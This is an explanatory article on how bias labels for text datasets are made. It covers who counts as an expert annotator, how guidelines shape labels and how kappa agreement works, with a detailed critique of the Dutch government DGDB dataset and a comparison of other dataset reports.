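# Labelling bias in text: who counts as an expert annotator and how written guidelines shape the labels

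## What a bias label is and how agreement is measured

A bias label is a reader's mark on a piece of text, recording that its wording is unfair to some group of people. Researchers collect thousands of these labels to build and test software that detects biased wording. The labels depend on judgement, and careful readers can judge the same words differently. In *Detecting Linguistic Bias in Government Documents Using Large language Models*, de Swart, Den Hengst and Chen (2025) asked annotators to look for bias in Dutch government documents. The annotators disagreed about a sentence that begins "The Tax Authority is working with affected parents". Without misreading the sentence, one reader can take "parents" as an ordinary description and another can object that it excludes caregivers who are not parents.

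Labels such as "hateful", "toxic" and "offensive" are subjective harm labels, which means that informed people can reasonably disagree about them. Agreement depends heavily on the question as well as the material. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four pictures of animals. People will nearly always agree when sorting the pictures into cats and dogs, but they will often disagree about whether each animal looks calm, neutral or playful.

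Biased text may also do harm through something it implies but doesn't state. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". No word in it is offensive, but most listeners will infer that the speaker thinks women are less qualified. An annotator (someone who labels texts for a dataset) has to decide whether that inference is fair and whether it makes the sentence biased.

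In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that researchers working on the same task often meant different things by "bias". About 16% of the papers gave only a vague reason for the work or none at all. Blodgett and colleagues point out that calling something biased is a value judgement, so researchers should explain which harm they mean and whom it affects.

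### From single judgements to a dataset

Sap and colleagues built a corpus of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and websites known for hate speech. Three people answered a fixed set of questions about each post: whether it was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, whether it was lewd, whether it targeted a group (and if so, which group and with what stereotype), and whether the author seemed to belong to that group. This produced roughly 150,000 structured records. Sap and colleagues trained two early language models on part of this material to reproduce the answers, then scored the models on posts held back from training.

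The annotators' judgements are therefore used twice, first to train the model and then to test it. If the annotators all missed the same kind of bias, it would be missing from both the training and the test labels, so a high test score would not reveal the problem.

The annotators in this case were crowd workers, people who take paid tasks through an online platform, usually with little training. Sap and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk and admitted only workers in the United States and Canada, of whom 82% were white. Other projects use expert annotators, but a dataset's creators may call someone an expert because of a job, a degree, a training session, activism or lived experience. Earlier projects have recruited feminist activists, and women journalists who labelled harassment aimed at themselves. Voluntary annotation means only that people chose to take part, so volunteers may or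 may not be experts. The 14 government employees who labelled the Dutch documents were volunteers, and de Swart and colleagues also call them experts.

Researchers commonly treat the expert's answer as the right one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees saw human experts as the gold standard, although most could not afford to use them regularly. Some projects have experts label a small share of the items and then check other annotators' labels against these "gold labels". This method assumes that the experts are right, which is hard to establish when the label is subjective.

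Annotators normally work from annotation guidelines, which contain written definitions, rules and examples. The Dutch guidelines, for instance, sort listed words into prohibited, conditionally biased and context-sensitive terms. When annotators still disagree on a label, majority voting is the most common way to settle it, as Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Majority Voting*. The alternative is adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the disputed item or another person decides it.

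These procedures can change what a dataset contains. In AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages, three or four annotators label each post "hate", "abuse" or "neutral". Belay and colleagues report that in five of the languages, "hate" took precedence when four annotators split two against two. A post that two of the four annotators thought neutral could then be labelled hate speech. There may be good reasons for the rule (a moderator might prefer false alarms to missed cases), but it means the label depends on the rule as well as on the annotators' judgments.

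### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether a split vote is a problem depends on what the dataset is for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a single belief stated in the guidelines, whatever their own views. A social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs these labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, and the researchers keep the differences as data, much as a survey does.

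Suppose that five annotators label the Tax Authority sentence and split three to two. Under the prescriptive approach, the guidelines ought to yield one answer, so either somebody misapplied them or they do not settle whether "parents" excludes other caregivers. Röttger and colleagues describe such disagreement as "a call to action", either to correct the labels or to rewrite the guideline. Under the descriptive approach, the same split may show that readers disagree about the word, which is what the researchers wanted to learn. But it may also come from an annotator clicking the wrong button, and without a specified correct answer, researchers cannot tell from the labels whether one is a mistake or an opinion.

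The descriptive approach is also difficult in practice, because researchers need many readers for each text to learn how a population divides over it. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Most datasets instead have thousands of texts with a handful of annotators each, so a two-to-one vote is poor evidence of what the wider public thinks. A team that collects personal opinions and then reduces them to a majority label also discards the differences of opinion it set out to record.

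Many datasets don't follow either approach cleanly. Sap and colleagues asked whether a post could be offensive "to anyone", which required workers to guess how other people might react rather than give their own opinion or apply a detailed rule. Röttger and colleagues consider this kind of mixture the worst option, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the labels represent a policy or a range of views. They also found in a randomised test that detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply.

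### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items on which two people chose the same label. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), the usual correction for two annotators, asks how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

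A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. In the following invented example, annotators A and B label the same 100 sentences.

| | B: biased | B: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: biased** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **A: not biased** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Annotators A and B agree on 15 + 70 = 85 of the 100 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each annotator used "biased" at their own rate but independently of the other. A uses it 20% of the time and B 25%, so both would choose it for 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the sentences. Both would choose "not biased" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so chance agreement is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. This gives κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, which means the annotators achieved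 a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Fleiss' κ extends the calculation to three or more annotators by averaging agreement over all pairs of labels on each item. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle items that some annotators skipped. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that Fleiss' κ requires the same number of labels for every item and that α also works for graded scales.

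The choice of agreement coefficient matters in crowd work, where the annotators change from item to item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises a hate-speech study that computed Cohen's κ for each pair of workers from a rotating pool and reported the average. That average mixes differences between the pairs of workers with agreement about the texts. The study should have used Fleiss' κ or α instead.

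There is no fixed value of κ at which labels become good enough. A popular scale calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and the example above falls just below that range. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) found recommended minimums ranging from 0.4 to 0.8, and they argue that the acceptable value depends on how much interpretation the task requires and what the labels are for.

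### The effect of a rare label

Chance agreement depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that carry a given label. Suppose A and B label another 100 sentences, in which bias is rarer. Both mark 2 sentences as biased, A alone marks 8, B alone marks 7, and neither marks the other 83. They still agree on 85 sentences. But A now labels 90% of the sentences "not biased" and B labels 91%, so chance agreement rises to about 0.83 and κ falls to 0.13.

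This happens in the Social Bias Frames corpus. The last column below is calculated from the agreement and α that Sap and colleagues report.

| Question about the post | Share of "yes" answers | Raw agreement | α | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive? | 44.8% | 76% | 0.51 | 51% |
| Is it lewd? | 7.9% | 94% | 0.62 | 84% |
| Does the author seem to belong to the group? | 4.6% | 94% | 0.17 | 93% |

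Workers agreed 94% of the time on the question about group membership (in-group speech), which makes it look like one of the easiest, but its α is by far the lowest of the three. Workers answered "yes" so rarely that they would have agreed about 93% of the time by chance. On lewdness, the same 94% is about ten points above chance. Sap and colleagues attribute the low α on in-group speech to this skew and to the delicacy of the judgement. Averaged over the corpus, workers agreed 82.4% of the time with an α of 0.45, but these averages don't show how much the questions differ.

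Researchers have long disagreed about whether κ understates agreement when one label dominates. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, complained that their field had largely neglected the effect of prevalence, and James describes an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and changes less when one label dominates. For harm labels, though, a low κ usually indicates real disagreement about which sentences are harmful. In the second invented example, the annotators agreed on 2 of the 17 sentences that at least one of them marked as biased, compared with 15 of 30 in the first. When harms are rare, raw agreement consists mostly of agreement on harmless sentences, but the purpose of a dataset of biased text is to capture the harmful ones. κ values from two datasets are therefore hard to compare without the base rates.

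### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, meaning consistency. They do not measure label validity, which is whether a label captures the bias or harm it is meant to capture. Thomas and colleagues, who work on education data, give the example of a team that defines student engagement as raising hands. Its members could agree perfectly and still miss every pupil who follows the lesson silently.

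A guideline for text would fail in the same way if it told annotators to mark every sentence containing a slur as biased, and no others. Two attentive people could apply it with a κ of 1. They would both leave the sentence about lowering standards to hire women unmarked and mark a post in which someone uses a reclaimed slur about their own group. Simplifying the rule raises agreement, but here it does so by leaving out most of the harm.

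Agreement can also rise without the labels getting better. James cites evidence that tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgements, which may coincide more often than careful ones. James also warns that a uniform group of experts can agree closely because its members share the same biases. High agreement among experts is therefore weaker evidence of good labels if they all learned the same definition in the same place.

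Low agreement still counts against validity when each sentence in the dataset is supposed to have one right answer. If A and B contradict each other on 15 sentences out of 100, one of them is wrong on each of those 15, and they may both be wrong on some of the other 85.

Harvey and colleagues treat annotation as a form of measurement with four steps: define the concept, turn the definition into an instrument (here, the questions and guidelines), apply it, and examine the results. Agreement between annotators is relevant to only part of the last step. To test validity, a team could ask people who know the relevant theory whether the guidelines cover the whole concept, or compare the labels with trustworthy labels for something closely related. The second test is often impossible in practice. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of negation datasets in which a third of the datasets had no guidelines,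 so nobody could tell whether two datasets measured the same thing.

Several of their interviewees knew that high agreement did not mean correct labels. They pursued it anyway because they felt outsiders would not accept their annotations without it.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can end up with different labels for at least three reasons:

- **Error.** An annotator was tired, skimmed the text or did not follow the instructions.
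- **Unclear guidelines.** The instructions do not determine an answer, so each annotator fills the gap in their own way.
- **A real difference of view.** The annotators understand the text and the task, and they disagree about what is harmful.

Harvey and colleagues divide the causes more finely, separating out cases in which the text lacks the information needed to judge it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which a reader cannot judge without knowing who wrote it. Better guidelines will not solve this problem, since they cannot identify the writer of each text.

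The first invented table, with a κ of 0.57, could have arisen in three ways. B may have worked late and marked ten harmless sentences by accident. The guidelines may have had no rule for words like "parents", so B read such words strictly and A loosely. Or B may believe that those ten sentences demean people, while A does not. κ depends only on the counts, so it is the same in all three cases. But the remedy is to retrain B in the first case, rewrite the guidelines in the second, and keep both labels in the third.

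*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) examines why its annotators disagreed. Three annotators per language read Reddit comments in context and described what each toxic comment implied. When they labelled the kind of claim a comment made, such as one about a group's behaviour or its inherent qualities, Fleiss' κ for the English comments was 0.06, hardly better than chance. The annotators then reviewed 47 English comments together. They had given identical answers about the kind of claim for 38% of these comments. Errors explained the disagreement in another 11%. In 23%, the answers differed but were all correct, because a comment can imply more than one thing. The annotators attributed 15% to differences of perspective and could not fully resolve the remaining 13%.

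The annotators could mostly reconcile their answers even though the coefficient was close to zero, and nobody could have worked out that breakdown from the 0.06 alone. However, they were judging their own work with the others' answers in front of them, and may have been generous. The 47 comments were also a favourable selection out of 499, since all three annotators had already agreed on the earlier questions, including whether the comment was toxic.

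Giving annotators the same items again some weeks later can help to separate the causes of disagreement. A person who contradicts their own earlier labels is probably guessing or careless, whereas one who repeats them and still differs from a colleague more likely holds a different view or reads the guidelines differently. Harvey and colleagues recommend this check, and also letting annotators say that an item cannot be labelled. Few teams repeat items. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a test, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Without such checks, managers tend to assume error. In another study they cite, managers faced with widespread disagreement rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them, although disagreement on that scale more often points to a fault in the instructions or the data.

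## A dataset report in detail: Dutch government documents

De Swart and colleagues published their labelled sentences as the Dutch Government Data for Bias Detection (DGDB). It contains roughly 3,700 sentences from papers of the Dutch House of Representatives, each labelled "biased" or "not biased". Other researchers have started to treat these labels as correct answers. For example, *The "10th Juror"* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score a detection system built from several language models. That only makes sense if the labels are good, and the original report gives enough detail to check this in part.

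### From style guides to keywords

The team searched parliamentary papers for sentences containing any of 120 keywords from two Dutch guides to inclusive wording. The National Museum of World Cultures' *Words Matter* (2018) helps museum staff write labels and catalogue entries. Code Diversiteit & Inclusie's *Waarden voor een nieuwe taal* (2021) ("Values for a new language") gives similar advice to people in the arts. Mounir Samuel wrote it for that sector only, but government, business and the media soon started using it, as Samuel recalled in *Je mag ook niets meer zeggen* (2023).

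Neither guide is a blacklist. In the foreword to *Words Matter*, the museum's director asks readers not to treat it as a clear-cut list of good and bad words and predicts that it will never be complete. The second guide has a similar disclaimer in its introduction. (In their bibliography, de Swart and colleagues list the museum's book as a "complete guide". Its actual Dutch subtitle is "an incomplete guide".)

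Much of the advice is conditional. The National Museum of World Cultures accepts "dwarf" in a medical diagnosis, "Caucasian" for people from the Caucasus and "exotic" for plants and animals. It objects to saying that someone "discovered" an inhabited continent, but not that someone discovered how a machine works. The DGDB keyword list includes the Dutch equivalents of all four words, without the conditions. It also includes some of the words that the second guide recommends. Code Diversiteit & Inclusie advises writers to use *zwart* (black) instead of *bruin* or *donker* (brown or dark), and *praktisch geschoold* (practically trained) instead of *lager opgeleid* (lower educated), but all five terms are keywords.

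This does no harm as long as a keyword is only a reason to look at a sentence, and de Swart and colleagues accept that context is essential for most of the terms. It becomes a problem when a word automatically makes a sentence count as biased, because advice about when to use the word is then treated as a rule that every sentence containing it is biased.

The team also sorted the keywords into nine topics, such as religion, migration and education. The topics describe the keywords, not the sentences that contain them. *Stroom* is under migration because people write about a "stream" of refugees, but it also means electric current, so a sentence about power cuts would add to the migration count. Miao and colleagues nevertheless treat the nine topics as kinds of bias and assign a separate AI reviewer to each.

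Anyone repeating the search will also find that the published list of 118 terms is slightly incomplete. It omits the words for "racism" and "privilege", although both appear in the results for individual terms.

### The annotators and their sessions

The search covered documents from 2010 onwards, mainly ministerial notes, explanatory memoranda, ministerial reports and their attachments. It produced 42,800 matches across more than 238,000 pages. After removing duplicates, the team had 12,076 sentences.

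De Swart and colleagues call their 14 government volunteers experts because of their specialisms, which included discrimination, racism and bias. All were native speakers who knew government documents. The report doesn't give their job titles or years of experience, or mention any test of their judgement. Annotators joined sessions when they were available, and the team made sure that each session included experts on bias, discrimination and racism. This could mean that every session covered all three fields, or that some of those present were not specialists. Despite their expertise, the annotators found the work hard, partly because labelling was unfamiliar to them.

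The annotation team agreed on guidelines that it had adapted from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of paired sentences for testing language models for stereotypes. Seven annotators tried a first version, and the team added examples in response to their comments. The guidelines also cover flattering stereotypes. For example, "women are more emotionally mature" is biased because it implies that men are less so. Each session began with a discussion of the definitions, followed by training.

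In the first session, seven people labelled a random sample of 1,800 sentences. In the second, eight people, including three from the first session, labelled another 1,547 random sentences. For the third, the team chose 1,007 sentences with keywords that had not yet come up. This makes the dataset more varied, but it also means the dataset is no longer a random sample of the matches. Annotators could mark a sentence "not biased", "biased", "unsure" or "exclude". They later relabelled the sentences marked "unsure", and the team encouraged them to discuss difficult cases.

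The three sessions add up to 4,354 sentences, or 36% of the 12,076. Of these, 3,747 reached the final dataset. The other 607 presumably include the sentences marked "exclude", but there is no breakdown. If annotators used "exclude" for sentences they found too hard to judge, the remaining sentences would be easier to label than government prose in general.

De Swart and colleagues also give a second total, 3,632, without explaining the difference. The count of biased sentences (948) goes with the larger total, for a base rate of 25.3%. But the sizes of the training sets fit the smaller one. They imply 2,137 sentences before any resampling, which is 60% of what remains of the 3,632 after removing 69 sentences that the team held out because their keywords were rare. So there may have been two versions of the dataset. The calculations below use 25.3%; the smaller total would give 26.1%, which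 makes little difference.

### Three groups of terms and one rule

To make labelling easier, the team divided the keywords into prohibited, conditionally biased and context-sensitive terms. Writers should use a prohibited term only in a direct quotation or to explain why it is harmful. For example, they can replace *gehandicapte* (handicapped person) with *persoon met beperkingen* (person with disabilities). A conditionally biased term, such as the name of a religion, is biased in some uses but not others. A context-sensitive term, such as "parents", "man" or "background", is neutral in isolation but can become biased in a particular sentence.

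De Swart and colleagues illustrate the groups with five sentences. The last column is an interpretation of why each one gets its label.

| Sentence | Term group | Label | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The handicapped often have additional expenses" | Prohibited | Biased | The word itself |
| "Islam considers the Quran to be literally written by Allah" | Conditionally biased | Not biased | It describes a belief |
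| "Islam has therefore declared war on the Netherlands" | Conditionally biased | Biased | It attributes hostility to a whole religion |
| "The influx of container shuttles by rail" | Context-sensitive | Not biased | It isn't about people |
| "2022 showed a large influx of refugees" | Context-sensitive | Biased | It likens people to a flood |

The formal rule is shorter. A sentence is biased if it meets either of these conditions:

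1. It contains a prohibited term.
2. It shows bias, such as stereotyping, exclusion, a power imbalance or prejudice, **and** that bias targets a specific group.

The three groups therefore lead to only two procedures. For a prohibited term, the annotator needs to recognise the word. For a word in either of the other two groups, the annotator has to judge the sentence under condition 2, and which of the two groups the word belongs to doesn't affect the label.

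The rule also conflicts with the definition of the prohibited group. For example, a policy memorandum might say, "Several respondents objected to the word *gehandicapte* because it reduces people to their disability." The group's definition allows this use because the sentence explains why the word is harmful. Condition 2 doesn't apply either, because the sentence stereotypes nobody. An annotator who relies on the group's definition will mark it "not biased".

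Under the formal rule, the same sentence counts as biased. It contains a prohibited term, and condition 1, which describes such terms as "universally inappropriate", has no exception for quotation or explanation. A memorandum criticising the word would get the same label as one that uses it thoughtlessly. Two attentive annotators could disagree because they followed different sentences in the instructions. This may happen fairly often with parliamentary papers, which quote interviews and refer to older laws by name. The title of a law is a harder case because it's neither clearly a quotation nor an explanation of harm. De Swart and colleagues don't report which version the annotators followed.

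Condition 2 has a different weakness. It is partly circular, because a sentence counts as biased if it shows bias. The four examples of bias narrow this a little but leave much of the decision to the annotator. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, condition 1 is prescriptive, while condition 2 moves towards descriptive annotation, even though the project is meant to produce one correct label per sentence.

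The refugee sentence shows how much a label can depend on what annotators already know and believe. Read literally, the sentence reports that many refugees arrived in 2022, and nothing in condition 2 makes that a prejudice. The argument against it is in the second style guide, where Code Diversiteit & Inclusie advises against describing people as natural phenomena, as in "a tsunami of refugees". Annotators who know and accept this advice will mark the sentence as biased, while others may read it as a statistic. Including the example in the guidelines makes clear how to label "influx", but annotators must still judge other metaphors themselves.

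The rule also doesn't fully match the theory behind it. De Swart and colleagues define linguistic bias as a systematic difference in the words people choose for different social groups. Seeing such a difference requires comparing how those groups are described. Code Diversiteit & Inclusie gives the example that Dutch speakers tend to call white teenage boys *gozers* (guys) and teenage boys of colour *gastjes*, a diminutive with a belittling tone. A sentence with either word could look harmless by itself. An annotator who labels one sentence at a time cannot see the pattern, however expert, so the labels can capture at most part of what the definition covers.

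### What a κ of 0.35 means here

Agreement among the annotators was low. De Swart and colleagues report a Fleiss' κ of 0.35, based on 255 annotations by three of the most experienced annotators. They don't give the raw agreement, but we can estimate it by assuming that these annotations had the same base rate as the whole dataset, 25.3% biased:

Chance agreement = 0.253² + 0.747² ≈ 0.622

Raw agreement = 0.622 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.622) ≈ 0.754

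So under that assumption, two of these annotators would have agreed on about 75% of the sentences. If 40% of the sentences in the sample were biased instead, the same κ would mean raw agreement of only 69%.

Most of that 75% is agreement about sentences that are not biased. Under the same assumption, when one annotator marked a sentence "biased", a second would have agreed only 51% of the time, compared with 84% for "not biased". Out of 100 sentences, two annotators would each mark about 25 as biased but agree on only about 13 of them.

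With three annotators and two labels, the average agreement also shows how often the vote was split. All three pairs of annotators agree on a unanimous sentence, but only one pair agrees when the vote is two to one. An average of 75% therefore means that the three experienced annotators were unanimous on about 63% of the sentences and that one disagreed with the other two on about 37%.

The sample size is unclear because "255 annotations" could mean 255 sentences with three labels each, or 255 labels in total, which would be exactly 85 sentences. A rough 95% margin of error puts κ between about 0.26 and 0.44 in the first case and between 0.19 and 0.51 in the second. Either way, the sample is a small part of the dataset (7% or 2%).

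It is also unclear whether the three people worked independently. An expert resolved the uncertain cases, and annotators were free to discuss difficult sentences. If either happened before the team calculated κ, the score overstates how well the annotators agreed on their own. De Swart and colleagues report only the final result. Labels from before and after discussion would have shown how many people changed their minds, and whether they moved towards one another or towards the most senior person.

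There is no agreement figure for the other eleven annotators. They could have been less consistent than the three veterans, or more consistent if long experience leads people to firmer and more divergent views. The report also doesn't state how many people labelled each sentence. If most sentences had a single annotator, then most of DGDB consists of individual opinions, many of them from people whose reliability nobody measured.

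De Swart and colleagues describe 0.35 as low compared with other tasks but in line with similar datasets. They support this with a table of published scores:

| Task | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Dutch government documents (DGDB) | κ = 0.35 |
| Bias | Wikipedia | κ = 0.38* |
| Bias | Conservapedia, a conservative online encyclopedia | κ = 0.35 |
| Bias | English-language news | κ = 0.21 |
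| Hate speech | Dutch tweets | κ = 0.57 |
| Hate speech | Facebook messages in several languages | α ≤ 0.52 |
| Testing models for stereotypes | Sentence pairs by crowd workers | κ = 0.46* |
| Gender bias | Wikipedia sentence pairs | κ = 0.73* |
| Gender bias | Wikipedia pronouns and names | κ = 0.74 |

\* Calculated by de Swart and colleagues from other published figures.

The claim holds for the three other datasets on general bias, but the comparison is loose because the table has no base rates. The two high scores are also less relevant than they look. In the dataset with a κ of 0.74, annotators decided which person a pronoun refers to. This is a question of reading comprehension, so people can agree on it without agreeing on what is sexist.

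I would not take much comfort from the similar scores either.

Four low results may mean that bias is hard to judge in any text, but they would also occur if all four teams had left the same questions unanswered in their guidelines.

The Tax Authority sentence about "affected parents", which De Swart and colleagues cite as a typical disagreement, suggests that open questions were at least part of the problem. Leaving out other caregivers may count as exclusion, one of the kinds of bias in condition 2, so the first half of the condition may apply. The second half requires the bias to target a specific group, and the rule doesn't specify whether a sentence targets caregivers by failing to mention them. A line in the guidelines about omitted groups would settle this, whereas more expertise in discrimination would not.

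The sentence probably concerns the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the Tax Authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If so, "affected parents" may just be the usual name for the people seeking compensation. De Swart and colleagues kept the text surrounding each match, but they don't say whether annotators saw it when they labelled the sentence, or which label the sentence received.

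### How a prohibited list raises agreement

The κ of 0.35 covers all three term groups together, which makes it hard to interpret. An annotator can apply condition 1 by spotting a word, so agreement on it should be close to perfect, except on quotations. A sample with more sentences containing prohibited terms will therefore have a higher κ.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Annotators A and B label 80 sentences that all require judgement. Each marks 25% of the 80 as biased, and their labels match on 75% of the 80. Then they label 20 more sentences, each containing a prohibited term, and mark all of them as biased.

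| | 80 contextual sentences | With 20 prohibited-term sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "biased" | 10 | 30 |
| Only A marks "biased" | 10 | 10 |
| Only B marks "biased" | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks "biased" | 50 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 62.5% | 52% |
| κ | 0.33 | 0.58 |

A and B still disagree about the same 20 sentences and judge no better than before, but κ has risen from (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.33 to (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58, about the same as in the Dutch hate-speech dataset. Roughly half of the increase comes from the extra agreement. The rest comes from the rise in the base rate from 25% to 40%, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Adding 20 obviously harmless sentences instead, such as ones about container shuttles, would raise κ only to 0.38.

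The conflict over quotations would undo some of the gain. If 4 of the 20 added sentences only quote the prohibited term, and A follows the group's definition while B follows the formal rule, they would disagree about those four and κ would drop to 0.49.

The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to DGDB, starting from its overall κ of 0.35. If 5% of the sentences in the agreement sample contained a prohibited term and the annotators agreed on all of them, κ on the remaining sentences would have to be about 0.23. If the share were 10%, κ on the rest would be about 0.03, barely better than chance. Nobody outside the team knows the real share, but 5% is plausible, because terms about disability occur 200 times in the dataset and some of them (though not all) are probably prohibited.

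Agreement of this kind can be useful. If a ministry decides that its staff should stop writing *gehandicapte*, it needs labels that reliably identify the word. There's also a serious argument that the word does harm in any sentence, because it defines people by a disability. But in that case the people who drew up the list made the judgement, and the annotators' agreement shows only that they can find the word.

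Reporting κ separately for each term group would have settled much of this. Outsiders cannot calculate these values because de Swart and colleagues used the groups only to help annotators and left them out of the released data. The published keyword list also doesn't show which group each term belongs to.

### Bias without a keyword

The team searched by keyword, so DGDB does not cover bias expressed without any of the listed words. Miao and colleagues give the example of an official who writes that an applicant speaks poor Dutch, and concludes that the applicant has not integrated and is more likely to be deceiving the authorities on purpose. The reasoning is plainly prejudiced, but the Dutch sentence contains no term from the published list. The search would have missed it, and no annotator would have been able to label it.

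Searching by keyword saves annotators time. Even in DGDB, about three in four sentences are not biased. Biased sentences are presumably much rarer in ordinary government prose, so annotators working from a random sample would spend most of their time on sentences about budgets and procedures. De Swart and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword list may be incomplete but consider this a relatively minor limitation. They argue that ideas about bias change over time, so a dataset built without a list would also miss some bias.

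That is true, but it doesn't show how much this particular search missed. The team could have checked by asking the same annotators to label a few hundred sentences without keywords. If almost none were biased, that would have suggested that the list missed little. Without that check, the 25.3% base rate can't be used to estimate how common bias is in Dutch government documents. It isn't a reliable estimate even for sentences with keywords, because the team deliberately favoured rarer terms in the third session.

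Coverage of the listed words is uneven too. Only 48 of the 120 keywords appear in the final dataset, even though the third session targeted missing ones. The most frequent keyword occurs 560 times, while twelve others occur ten times or fewer, and at least one occurs only once. For the rarest words, the dataset may contain little more than one or two people's opinions of one or two sentences.

De Swart and colleagues suggest that researchers could translate the list to build similar datasets in other languages, but some of the distinctions would be lost. For example, both style guides recommend *wit* instead of *blank* for white people because *blank* also suggests purity, but both words translate into English as "white".

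## Dataset reports compared: who was called an expert and who volunteered

The 14 Dutch volunteers counted as experts because they specialised in subjects such as discrimination. Other teams have used the word for different kinds of people, and they don't always agree on whether the same annotators qualify. In 2021, Ella Guest and colleagues published a misogyny dataset with "expert annotated" in its title. In *Biasly*, Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) compare that dataset with their own and list the 2021 annotators only as "trained". They keep "domain experts" for their own annotators and those of two other teams.

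### The grounds for calling someone an expert

The simplest reason to call someone an expert is their occupation. A civil servant who reads ministerial notes every day knows what a stock phrase normally means in them, but may not know how it sounds to the people it describes.

Sheppard and colleagues hired people with a background in linguistics or gender studies to look for subtle misogyny in film subtitles. Linguists learn to separate what a speaker states from what the speaker implies, and gender studies should help people recognise a stereotype in a compliment. But people don't learn from either subject how most viewers would hear a line.

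People who work professionally with a kind of text know how it is produced. In *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, Havens, Terras and colleagues hired PhD students with experience in gender studies or archives to label catalogue descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archives. An archivist may be able to tell whether a woman's entry is short because the cataloguer ignored her or because the papers contain little about her, but that doesn't settle whether the entry is biased.

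Some teams produce their experts partly by training them. Salavati, Song and colleagues, in *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence*, describe a project called BRICC (Bias Reduction in Curricula Content), which taught medical students and possibly more senior people to find bias in teaching material. Training helps people apply a rule in the same way, but it can't show that the rule is right. (BABE, a dataset of biased news sentences, also relies on trained students, whereas Zeerak Waseem's hate-speech study used activists.)

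The last reason for calling annotators experts is that they belong to the group the text describes. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) used three annotators who knew New Zealand's population, one of whom was Māori. Members of a group know how a word has affected them, but not necessarily how it affects other members or what its author intended.

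A team may also use the researchers available to it. For *An Annotation Protocol for Diachronic Evaluation of Semantic Drift in Disability Sources*, Jain, Di Bonaventura and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people from their university to label disability terms in historical texts. Eleven had a background in computer science and one in linguistics.

| Dataset | Annotators | Training and pay | Labels | Treatment of disagreement | Agreement | Not stated in the account of the annotation |
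|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles (Sheppard and colleagues) | 10 people with, or studying for, degrees in linguistics or gender studies | Pilot rounds and workshops; 25 Canadian dollars an hour | Misogyny (yes or no), 12 types, severity | One "yes" out of three is enough | Fleiss' κ = 0.47 | Agreement within each discipline |
| Medical teaching material (Salavati and colleagues) | Fourth-year medical students or above | Training by a physician; manual of over 20 pages | Bias, potential bias, non-bias, review; 17 types of bias | Discussion until consensus | None given | Number of annotators, pay, labels before discussion |
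| Archive catalogue (Havens and colleagues) | 4 hired PhD students and a lead annotator | Written instructions; £18.52 an hour for the four | 11 labels for gendered and biased language | Majority vote for some labels; everyone's labels kept for others | F1 from 0.07 to 0.98 | Training sessions, agreement corrected for chance |
| Historical disability terms (Jain and colleagues) | 12 university researchers | Introduction at a workshop | Type of use, offensiveness, type of disability | Differences kept as data | Fleiss' κ from −0.15 to 0.36, and one score of 1.00 | Pay, whether any annotator was disabled |
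| Machine-written texts about New Zealanders (Yogarajan and colleagues) | 3 men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree | A short definition and two examples | Positive, neutral, negative, unclear | Left open | All three agreed on 96 of 285 texts | Recruitment, pay, agreement corrected for chance |

### How one vote in three makes a label

Sheppard and colleagues cut the subtitles of recent American films into three-sentence passages and selected 10,000. Three people labelled each passage, two from one discipline and one from the other.

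The annotators also helped write the guidelines. In a pilot round, they had no list of categories and noted whatever misogynistic beliefs they saw. The project's specialists then turned these notes into 12 types at a workshop. The Dutch guidelines gave conflicting instructions on slurs, and after consultation the team decided that a passage is misogynistic if it uses a slur, even as a joke or in a reclaimed sense, but not if it merely describes one. They included reclaimed slurs because three sentences often give too little context to identify them, and the team wanted to find everything that *could* be misogynistic.

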